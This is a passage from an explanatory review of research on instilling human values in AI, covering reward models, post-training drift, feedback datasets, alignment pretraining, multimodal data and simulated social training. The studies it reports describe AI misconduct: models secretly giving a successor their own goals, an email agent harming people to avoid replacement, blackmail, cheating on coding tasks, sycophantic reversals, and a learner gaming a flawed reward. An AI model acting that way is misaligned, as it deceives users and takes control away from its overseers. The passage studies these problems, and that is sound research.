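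Correcting a small number of well-chosen human choices can greatly improve a reward model's safety score, though. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the LMArena choices that most clearly favoured harmful answers over refusals. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, and did no worse on other tests.

### Love, freedom and the base model

A reward model starts as a language model, so it starts with that model's leanings. Christian and colleagues noticed this in two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same choices. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma rated versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama rated versions of "Freedom" highest.

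To see whether this was typical, they had ten leading reward models score words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. When ranking good things, Llama-based models placed words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships", lower. The difference was medium-sized. It also appeared in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma base models gave to the words, so it existed before anyone had collected feedback on those models.

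Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In runs with different amounts of data, the gap largely disappeared only at roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000.

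One-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation, and the models in the training experiments were small. A model's tendency to choose "freedom" over "love" may not affect its advice about a lease, but it could affect its advice to someone deciding whether to move abroad or stay near an ageing parent. The developer may have picked the base model for its performance without knowing about this tendency.

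### When values move during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models at many points in post-training to see when their values changed. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic. This method measures a model's stance on a topic, which is narrower than a value.

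Most of the shift in stance came from training on example answers, before any training on comparisons. When a Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of that training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples. In each case the model moved towards the most common stance in the examples. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

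Subsequent training on comparisons usually changed the model's stances much less. On abortion, the probability of a supportive answer rose by between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the training method, although one method raised it by 0.27 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the datasets were the cause, because the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in style. They tested this with 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. With direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, choosing the supportive answers raised support for immigration by 0.53. Choosing the opposing answers moved the model only partway towards opposition. With a reward model and the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, the stance hardly moved in either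 direction, though a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

The two studies used different kinds of feedback, which may explain why one finds a leaning from pretraining that outlasts tens of thousands of comparisons and the other finds models changing their stance almost at once. An example answer gives the model the exact words to learn from, while a comparison only ranks two finished answers. The reward models that Christian's team trained also started from versions of Llama and Gemma that had already been through post-training, yet they still differed over love and freedom. Presumably little in that training had addressed the difference. Post-training can therefore quickly change a stance that its examples express without changing a leaning that nobody thought to target.

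The base model can also influence the result twice. It supplies the old probabilities in the formula for the new ones, and the reward model that supplies the score may share its biases. If a developer builds the reward model from the same family and relies on the penalty to keep the trained model close to its starting point, both the reward model and the penalty introduce the same bias.

### Asking more people

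Better feedback might come from a wider range of people. HH-RLHF came from 115 raters, all working in English. Two later projects recruited raters from multiple countries.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Not in English | Median comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | 0% | Unknown |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% | 67 |

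*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 models. Participants first filled out a survey about themselves and what they wanted from an AI. Then they talked to the models, often about something controversial or important to them, and rated the answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

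Most participants agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful (average importance ratings were 86 to 89 out of 100). They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values (the average was 54, and ratings varied widely). What people said in the survey was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain this. All the participants spoke English, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

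Recruiting a wider range of people to compare answers doesn't help if the answers are all alike. Zhang's team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and their choices varied widely in every country. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in English. All 21 leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and together their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

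Some people who write that they are struggling with a loss would want an answer that speaks to their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious rater can only choose among those, and the dataset records nothing about religion. On average, only 15% of the sets of four that models produced in the usual way contained a traditional answer.

When the researchers asked a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They also tested what a model could learn from each kind of data, with GPT-4o making the choices. Training a model towards a particular value barely worked with ordinary candidates, but with the varied ones, the trained model expressed the value better than the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used this method of generating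 varied answers to build Community Alignment.

The models could write traditional answers but rarely did so unprompted, so in this case better feedback brought out something they had already learned from text. Raters still choose from what a model writes, so if the corpus lacks a group's way of thinking, the candidate answers will probably lack it too. Community Alignment partly avoids this limit by having raters explain 44% of their choices in their own words, and these explanations can hold far more than one bit of information.

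### Asking what people care about

The Meaning Alignment Institute used interviews instead of comparisons. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 people, representative of Americans in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. An interviewer built on GPT-4 then asked the participant what the chatbot should consider when answering.

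If a participant answered with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It summed up the answers on a card, which the participant could edit. The cards are more precise than a single word like "honesty", which can mean matching claims to the evidence for one person and speaking so that nobody misunderstands for another. Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

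Participants also read short stories about someone who moves from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. Their answers produced a network of 85 values joined by 100 links, each pointing to the value that most people judged wiser in a given situation. One of the highest-ranked values came from a woman who had considered an abortion herself, although nobody had set the system to give her more weight. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) recommends this method over voting because it doesn't treat values as competing preferences.

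89.1% of participants felt well represented, and people who had started with slogans were as likely as others to say the result expressed what they cared about. But GPT-4 asked the questions, drafted the cards and wrote the stories, so participants may have been agreeing partly with its wording. People can also endorse reasons that were never theirs, as the experiments with swapped photographs showed. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the network to future work, so there is no evidence yet that such a model would behave better.

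### What raters cannot judge on a screen

In all these projects, people judge text. A rater can say which advice about a failing marriage reads better but won't find out what happened to the marriage. Asking users a month later whether they took the advice and whether they regret it would provide evidence about its effects that raters' comparisons can't. Raters also can't report motives they are unaware of, so their explanations have the same weaknesses as other self-reports.

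Feedback contains a trace of people's social instincts. When a rater winces at the answer about disposing of the dog, their sympathy affects which answer they choose. But the reward model only learns which wording raters tend to prefer, and has nothing that would make a stranger's grief unpleasant to it. Developers also normally use the reward model only during training, so it doesn't keep rewarding kindness afterwards as an innate drive does.

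### Did raters teach models to agree?

Raters may also reward answers for agreeing with them. This is the usual explanation for sycophancy, the habit of going along with a user's opinion. Huang and Cai tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release, to find out when the habit develops (*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2026).

In one of the researchers' 240 moral stories, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers supplied the model's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had a user disagree without giving a reason. They measured how much more often the model reversed its verdict after this disagreement than after a neutral remark. The comparison matters because some early versions of the model reversed almost half of their verdicts without any pressure.

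Most models gave in to pressure before post-training began. For OLMo-3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of a reversal by 0.24 at the end of the main stage of pretraining. This effect grew to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps after the developers added data that included instructions and answers. Apertus 8B yielded little until it trained on example answers, when the effect rose from 0.10 to 0.27. From the base model to the released version, the effect increased in some models and decreased in others, typically by about 0.11.

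Most of these models therefore can't have first learned the habit from raters' preference for agreement. Some of it may come from text in which people back down when challenged, but Huang and Cai couldn't isolate the cause because the data and the training methods changed together.

Post-training largely determined which questions a model gave in on. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant both started from Llama 3.1 8B. When the user disagreed about the peanuts, Hermes-3's chance of reversing its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94, while the Meta model's rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. In general, the pattern of questions a base model gave in on predicted almost nothing about the released model's pattern, beyond the verdicts it would have changed anyway. In models trained on both example answers and comparisons, most of the final pattern was usually in place by the end of comparison training.

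The stories were short and allowed only two verdicts, so results may differ in longer conversations. But two assistants with similar average scores can still fail different users, and a developer who wants to know where an assistant will give in can't rely on tests of another assistant built from the same base model.

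## Can chosen or richer data close the gap?

Human feedback comes late, when a model has already learned most of what it knows, and it works best on behavior the model already shows. Some researchers would therefore rather change the training data. They can choose or rewrite the text, or add other kinds of data, such as video and brain recordings. Several large experiments have tested choosing the text, with mixed results. Researchers have also collected much of the other kinds of data, but they have rarely tested how it affects a model's values.

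### Eighty chosen answers

Even a very small amount of chosen text can change how a model writes. For *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models extra training on 80 questions with carefully written answers. One question asked what makes a person beautiful, and the answer explained that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. Raters then judged the models' answers to new questions without knowing which model had written each one. The retrained models' answers matched the researchers' chosen values better than the original models' did, and the largest model improved most.

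Eighty answers can't hold much information about human values. They more likely brought out something GPT-3 had already learned, which would also explain why the largest model benefited most.

### Reading about good and bad machines

Training data also includes descriptions of how AIs behave, in science fiction, news reports and warnings from safety researchers. Developers tell a finished model that it is an AI assistant, so it might behave like the AIs in those descriptions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models on data that differed mainly in its content about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

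The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI companies or fictional villains such as HAL 9000, or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This crude filter caught about 9% of the corpus, including a news report on a public discussion about the ethics of military AI. They trained the other two models on the ordinary text plus a small share, about 1%, of machine-written articles, lectures and film plots in which an AI faces a temptation. The AI gives in to it in one model's documents and resists it in the other's.

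The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from an AI safety textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action, before and after identical post-training.

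| Text about AI in the corpus | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% → 35% | 40% → 29% |
| Mostly removed | 31% → 31% | 22% → 25% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% → 27% | 40% → 19% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% → 13% | 6% → 10% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and most of the benefit remained after post-training. Adding text about badly behaved AIs did harm at first, but after post-training, the model trained on it made fewer bad choices than the model trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training can more easily remove a behaviour that appeared often in the pretraining data. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the models still made bad choices about 45% of the time after post-training.

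Timing mattered less for the good examples. A model that read them only in the last 1% of training before post-training made bad choices 15% of the time, versus 13% for one that read them throughout. But the rate was 24% for a model that read them over roughly the last tenth, so starting earlier didn't consistently help.

The main objection is that the questions resembled the documents. For each of the 2,671 questions, the researchers had language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the right choice. The model also improved on the textbook questions, which partly answers this objection. But those questions cover many of the same dangers, offer the same kind of choice between two actions, and came from the same question-writing model.

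Another experiment by Tice and colleagues strengthens the objection. They rewrote old novels to include a kind AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, and these stories helped far less than the targeted documents. They concede that the targeted documents may have helped more mainly because they resembled the test, but also point out that most of the text in novels is plot and scenery. The targeted documents barely changed the models' scores on broad personality traits such as agreeableness, which also suggests a narrow effect.

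Ordinary training, without special documents about AI, can produce similarly low scores. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of about the same size, chose the bad action 17% and 15% of the time on the matched questions. However, they were trained on much more text, so the comparison isn't fair.

It is also unclear whether values from pretraining are more durable. A draft of *Alignment Pretraining* that Tice's team posted online for comment reported that models drifted back towards their pretraining tendencies after further training on ordinary tasks. The team withdrew the claim, writing that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves", after they ran far more of that training and every model stayed roughly at the level it had reached after post-training.

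### When the documents help

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a harder test. OpenAI trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models, on either 230,000 of the documents about good AIs or the same number about bad ones. It then trained the copies on scored tasks such as mathematics and programming, with no safety training.

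On Tice's questions, the copy trained on documents about good AIs still did best and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, but the gaps were smaller. In conversation tests on behavior such as deception and blackmail, both kinds of document helped about equally. On one benchmark of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better. On agent tasks, such as programming problems that can be passed only by cheating, neither copy differed overall from a model trained without the extra documents.

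If models simply copied the AIs they read about, good and bad examples should have had opposite effects. OpenAI suggests that either kind may just make the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent in the model. It also says the documents may have been too few or come too late. Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, now accepts that its method isn't a complete solution. It is testing whether a good start can survive long training on scored tasks, the kind Byrnes expects to wear kindness away.

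The documents seem to do more when they explain the behaviour that post-training then demonstrates. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on identical conversations in which an assistant prefers certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one model on documents that attributed such preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first model went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political opinions.

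Li and colleagues then applied the method to a more serious subject, how an AI should regard its own replacement. They wrote guidance on this, trained models on documents about the guidance, and added example conversations that followed it. In the test, an email agent discovers that a company may replace it and can prevent this by causing harm. Harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. However, one of the models did about as well without the documents when it was trained on enough example conversations that included written reasoning.

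OpenAI followed its documents with training on mathematics and programming, while Li's team followed theirs with examples of the intended behaviour. This difference may explain why only Li's team found a large improvement in agents, although the models, documents and tests also differed. That explanation also fits the persona selection model, in which post-training picks out a character.

### Raising a model like a child

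In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose rewriting the whole training corpus. They argue that values added after pretraining are superficial, and that a model should learn values together with everything else, much as a child does. They would present the text as the experience of a single "I". Before the opening of *Moby Dick*, for example, the model would read "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*."

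The "I" would also have relationships with other people. The corpus might replace an encyclopedia article on forestry with a conversation in which a kind grandfather explains how to look after a forest. Values would be present from the first token, and the material would go from simple to difficult, starting with definitions of honesty, then historical cases of corruption, then dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. An existing language model would do the rewriting, since no group of people could rewrite trillions of words.

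Aydin and colleagues offer arguments but no experiments. A team that includes some of the same researchers has since tested two parts of the proposal, the first-person voice and the early start. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write first-person reflections based on a written set of principles. They inserted these reflections into about 10% of the documents in a corpus, choosing every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text.

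One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on them only at the end. After identical post-training, the first model followed the principles more closely. It also did better on moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, avoiding the risky option 19 percentage points more often. In smaller models trained on less text, the difference was only about 4 points. The first model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the second ranked learning and creativity highest.

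Late reflections, however, protected against jailbreaks at least as well as early ones. The benefits also shrank when the post-training answers didn't match the character in the reflections, which is similar to what Li's team found. Tice's documents worked well even when they came late, perhaps because the questions were so close to them. Minder's dilemmas were less familiar, but the model only had to choose between two written options, so they are weak evidence of how it would act.

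None of these experiments tested moving from simple to difficult material. The closest evidence comes from *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), which varied when models were trained on misaligned data. Models that started with 80% of it and ended with 5% behaved better at the end of pretraining than models trained in the opposite order, but later training removed less of the better-behaved models' remaining misbehaviour. So order can matter, and a model's behaviour at the end of pretraining is a poor guide to how easily developers can correct it.

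The social part of the proposal also remains untested. More fundamentally, Aydin and colleagues say that people develop empathy and trust by taking part in relationships, not by watching them, but a model that reads a scripted talk with a grandfather is still predicting text and has no relationship with him. The grandfather in their example also gives a self-interested reason for kindness when he says that if you are kind to others, they will be kind to you. A corpus full of such lessons might teach a model to value kindness for what it gets in return.

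Rewriting can't restore what people never wrote down, either. A language model trained on text will fill the gaps with guesses about ordinary life. Researchers need records other than writing to find out what people leave out.

### Cameras and microphones

A head-mounted camera records everyday acts, such as hugging someone or passing a spoon, as often as they happen while it is on. Such video could therefore correct a corpus that mentions murders far more often than hugs, and it would show how people use their hands, which models judge poorly from text. *Ego4D* (Grauman et al., 2022) collected about 3,670 hours of this video from more than 900 people in nine countries. That is a lot for the field, but it equals only about 230 days of one person's waking life. The project included tests of whether a program can detect when someone is looking at or talking to the wearer, but a program could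 pass them without identifying what either person wanted.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months (*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*). The model learned from the images and the words spoken around the child. Given a word, it chose the right one of four images about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that a model can learn what "ball" refers to from a small amount of natural experience. The experiment didn't test whether the model could learn why a child wants a ball. The camera doesn't record what the child wants, and behaviour alone isn't enough to determine someone's goals.

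Recordings of ordinary conversation would capture things that writing leaves out, such as hesitations, tone of voice and the favours people grant without comment. For the Spoken British National Corpus 2014 (Love, Dembry and colleagues, 2017), people recorded themselves talking with family and friends. The transcripts contain about 11.5 million words, and Olmo 3's training corpus is roughly half a million times as large. *The CANDOR corpus* (Reece, Cooney and colleagues, 2023) includes video and audio of 1,656 online conversations between strangers, along with both speakers' later reports of how they had felt. A learner could compare a polite smile with the boredom that the person later admitted to.

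But strangers on a video call don't behave like a family at breakfast, and the data on their feelings still comes from self-reports. Neither project trained a model on the recordings to see whether its values changed.

### Pulse and brain activity

People usually write about fear and pain afterwards, but a sensor can record the body's reaction as it happens. McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Visceral Machines*, measured people's pulse while they drove in a simulator. They trained a network to predict this reaction from the view ahead, then used its predictions as an extra reward for a program that was learning to drive. The program learned faster and had fewer collisions during training.

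This goes further than describing fear, because the human reaction became part of the program's objective. But a driving simulator has few moral choices in it, and a pulse is an ambiguous signal because it changes when someone is frightened, falls in love or climbs the stairs.

Brain recordings might reveal motives that people can't report. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they looked at crowdfunding appeals. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, helped forecast which appeals would raise enough money online weeks later, while the participants' own choices did not. The scans therefore contained information about other people's preferences that was missing from the participants' choices. But forecasting what a crowd will fund doesn't establish what any one person values, or whether they would approve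 of what motivates them.

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, used brain scans to recover the gist of stories that people were listening to. Each person had to spend about 16 hours in a scanner, and a decoder trained on one person failed on others. The decoder also relied on a language model to propose the wording. This kind of recording could capture thoughts that nobody writes down, but the output is still text, shaped partly by the language model's training data.

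### Learning generosity from a cooking game

Once behaviour has been collected, a machine still has to turn it into something like a value. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with 300 American adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a video game as a chef who had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. Another chef, in a separate kitchen, had to walk much further for onions. The player could leave an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left less time to make their own soup. The players didn't know that the other chef was a computer program.

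Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from each group's moves, and trained an agent on each one. The agent that learned from Latino players put more value on sharing, and still did in six kitchens with new layouts.

The researchers also tested the agents on a different problem, in which an agent with a regular income decided at each step whether to give some money to a poorer one. Every agent received a reward of 1 when it had money itself. When the other agent had money, the agent based on Latino players received 0.27 and the one based on White players received 0.08. As expected, the agent based on Latino players donated more often.

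This transfer is less impressive than it sounds because Oliveira and colleagues did the difficult part by hand, deciding that onions in the game corresponded to money in the new problem. They also didn't ask people from the two groups to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the agents' behaviour matched theirs. The researchers acknowledge both limits.

The difference between the groups also calls for some caution, because the White group was 78% female and the Latino group 52%, and the researchers note that gender may have influenced sharing. Sharing varied more within each group (standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.28) than between the group averages (a gap of 0.10), so an agent that learns a group's average would misjudge many of its members. Players who received help in one round also shared more in the next, so a few minutes of being helped changed the behaviour that the method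 treats as a cultural value.

Still, unlike a survey, the experiment let agents learn from small sacrifices people made, and it produced a reward that guided the agents' actions. It is an open question whether this would work in real life, where generosity can take many more forms than it does in a simple game.

### Keeping the ugly parts

The experiments suggest that explaining the cruelty in training data works better than deleting it. The well-behaved AIs in Tice and colleagues' documents often consider the harmful action before rejecting it, and the model trained with those documents did far better than the one trained with most text about AI removed. On personality questions about traits such as callousness, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance, and Tice and colleagues think it had learned too little about how an AI should behave. Minder and colleagues kept the harmful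 documents and added reflections to them. The resulting models resisted jailbreaks better than a model that hadn't learned from those documents.

None of this directly tests what a model knows about harm. A better test would check whether a model trained on a cleaned corpus can still recognise a controlling partner from a user's description of an ordinary week. Removing some material may also be worth the lost knowledge. Tice's team gives the example of detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

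### Who chooses, and who is watched

Someone has to write the principles, and what they write matters a lot. In the cheese experiment, the same conversations produced a model with pro-affordability values or one with pro-America values, depending on documents that a user would never see. Solaiman and Dennison based their 80 answers on American and international human rights law, and warned that the power to set a model's values "cannot rest in any one entity". If model raising works as Aydin and colleagues hope, the choice of principles will matter even more, because they want values that are hard to remove, and mistakes would be hard to remove too. The values would also come partly from whichever existing model did the rewriting.

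An AI that learns values from people's behaviour doesn't need a written list of them, but developers still have to choose whom it observes. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent could pick up a community's prejudices along with its generosity. They suggest filters to prevent this, but someone would have to decide what to filter out.

Privacy is a more serious problem for recordings than for public text. A woman who agrees to wear a camera can't agree on behalf of her children, her patients or a stranger crying on the bus. A recorded conversation may reveal a secret about a friend who isn't there. Pulse and brain data could expose fears and desires that a person has never told anyone.

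Asking everyone for consent would protect them, but it would also change the data. A man who bullies his family is unlikely to volunteer for a study that puts a camera in the kitchen, and people who do volunteer may be more patient while they are being recorded. The recordings might therefore contain too little cruelty, which is the opposite of the problem with written text.

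## Can simulation or built-in drives supply the missing motivation?

Even a complete record of human life would only show an agent what other people care about. A child also has adults who praise it and tell it off, and it is born caring whether they do. Some researchers therefore want AI agents to acquire social motives by living among others, or to have them built in. *Alignment is social* (2025) supports the first idea. It points out that every human society has to get self-interested people to act in ways that benefit others, and criticises AI researchers for treating values as the preferences of separate individuals.

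### A caregiver who leaves

Many children who were praised for sharing go on sharing as adults, even without the praise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a behaviour fades once its reward stops. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a toy model of how a behaviour might outlast its reward.

The learner moves around a 5×5 grid with three obstacles. Each step forward lowers its reward by 0.045, and a simulated caregiver adds 0.4 when the learner reaches a green square. A four-step walk to the square therefore earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. Once the caregiver leaves, the same walk earns −0.18, so the learner does better by staying where it is. An ordinary learner soon stopped reaching the square.

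A second learner had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the action. Its total reward was

reward = cost of moving + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted reward

where P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After the caregiver left, this learner went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

A learner that can predict a caregiver's praise could also learn new things by itself. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five, where their old habits often failed. A learner that practised there with only its predicted rewards did about as well as one with a real caregiver, and better than one that had stopped learning. This is possible because predicting whether one action deserves praise is easier than getting a whole sequence of actions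 right.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a different player reached its goal. The learner had to move a boulder out of that player's path. After the caregiver left, the learner with the extra network kept clearing the way for the other player, while the learner without that network stopped.

The method failed when the network was trained on only a twelfth of the usual data. The network made mistakes, which the learner exploited by walking in loops that earned predicted reward. Its reward rose while it reached the square less often. The choice of what to praise also matters. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a learner praised by the caregiver for moving the boulder might come to treat moving boulders as the goal.

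Unlike an assistant's reward model, this learner's internal reward keeps working after the caregiver is gone, which makes it more like an innate drive. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built in the most important motive by assuming that the learner wants the caregiver's reward. Their experiment shows how a wish for approval could grow into other values, but an AI would still need a source for that wish.

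### A penalty for betrayal

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) gave moral rewards to language models playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray the other. The table shows the model's points.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Model betrays | 4 | 1 |

In a single round, betrayal earns one more point whatever the opponent does. One of the moral rewards changes this by subtracting points when the model betrays an opponent that cooperated in the previous round. Suppose the opponent cooperated last time and the penalty is 3 points. Betrayal now earns 4 − 3 = 1 if the opponent cooperates again, and 1 − 3 = −2 if it doesn't. Cooperation still earns 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it is the better move in both. Any penalty above 1 has this effect. If the opponent betrayed the model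 last time, there is no penalty, and betrayal still earns more.

The researchers trained models against an opponent that copied the model's previous move. A model trained on points alone learned to betray. One trained on the penalty alone almost never betrayed a cooperator, and it also learned to cooperate in general, which the penalty didn't require. A model trained on both points and the penalty betrayed about half the time but still spared cooperators. Another model, rewarded for the two players' combined points, learned to cooperate. Models that had first learned to betray became more cooperative after moral training, though not as much as models given only moral training.

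The training overrode an instruction in every prompt to get "the highest possible score in points". The moves were called "action1" and "action2", so the models couldn't rely on what they had already learned about the word "cooperate".

This was a small experiment with real language models, and the game had only two moves, so a program could easily detect betrayal. Nobody knows how to write a similar check for betraying a friend's confidence. A selfish player who thought ahead would also cooperate with this opponent, since cooperating twice earns 6 points and betraying twice earns 5. The penalty for betrayal matters more against an opponent who never retaliates. It also applied only during training, so only a learned habit remains afterwards.

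### Growing up among simulated people

Ruibo Liu and other researchers simulated something closer to social life in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (2023). An agent built on a language model drafted an answer to a question, other agents criticised and rated it, and the first agent revised it. The researchers then trained a model on the drafts, criticisms and revisions. It did better on tests of social values than models trained by standard methods.

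Later projects used similar methods. In 2024, Xianghe Pang and colleagues had a model play the people its answer might affect, so that it could consider the consequences, and then trained it on the results. Users rated its answers as better aligned with human values than GPT-4's. The same year, in a project called SOTOPIA-π, Ruiyi Wang, Haofei Yu and colleagues trained a small model on role-played social situations. By GPT-4's ratings, it became about as good as GPT-4 at achieving its goals, but the researchers found that automatic ratings overestimated the abilities of agents trained this way. All three projects produced working models, but the models learned from transcripts of social interactions, and nothing in their training made them need company or approval.

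A common objection is that this is circular, because simulated people built from text have the same gaps as the text. Information theory supports the objection. If H stands for real people, C for the corpus, and S for a simulation made only from the corpus and chance, then

information in S about H ≤ information in C about H

For example, in a simulation built from text written before the lost-wallet experiment, shop staff would probably return fewer of the wallets that held more money. More time in the simulation would only make an agent more certain of this mistake. Chess programs can learn from playing themselves because the rules of chess are complete and correct. An agent in a simulated society learns from other people's reactions instead, and these come from the corpus, so they can repeat its errors.

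The objection is weaker when a model already has the knowledge but doesn't use it. An assistant that fails to schedule a rest for an elderly woman on moving day might schedule one after a simulated daughter complains. The objection also doesn't rule out simulation as a source of motivation. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver had no knowledge about people, but it still gave the learner something to pursue. Its mistakes would affect what the learner came to value. Developers can reduce these mistakes by including real people, as Oliveira and colleagues did in their cooking game, but that is much slower.

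### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think AI relies too much on human data in general (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025). They argue that an agent trained on the reasoning of people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People had to test such beliefs against the world to get past them, and Silver and Sutton think agents must do the same.

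Silver and Sutton would also base rewards on what happens after an answer is given, because raters judge an answer without seeing its effects. They call these rewards "grounded". For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, and someone who has taken a painkiller can report whether the headache went away.

Their proposal has two levels. Suppose a user asks an agent to improve their fitness. A network might then set the agent's reward to something like

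reward = a × hours of sleep + b × steps taken − c × resting heart rate

The user reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts a, b and c in response, so a few reports could guide a lot of learning from the sensors. Silver and Sutton think this could also correct dangerous goals. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that this can't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods.

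Learning from experience already works in mathematics. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It then reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But no sensor can measure a person's well-being as reliably as a program can check a proof. The proposal is still only an argument when applied to human values, and Silver and Sutton themselves call it a sketch.

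Both men now run companies based on this general approach. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, and is reportedly valued at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In a July 2026 talk, he admitted that he could not yet build the system he has designed, and said that human-level AI might take another five, ten or even twenty years (Hu Hanyan, 2026).

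### Shaking the step counter

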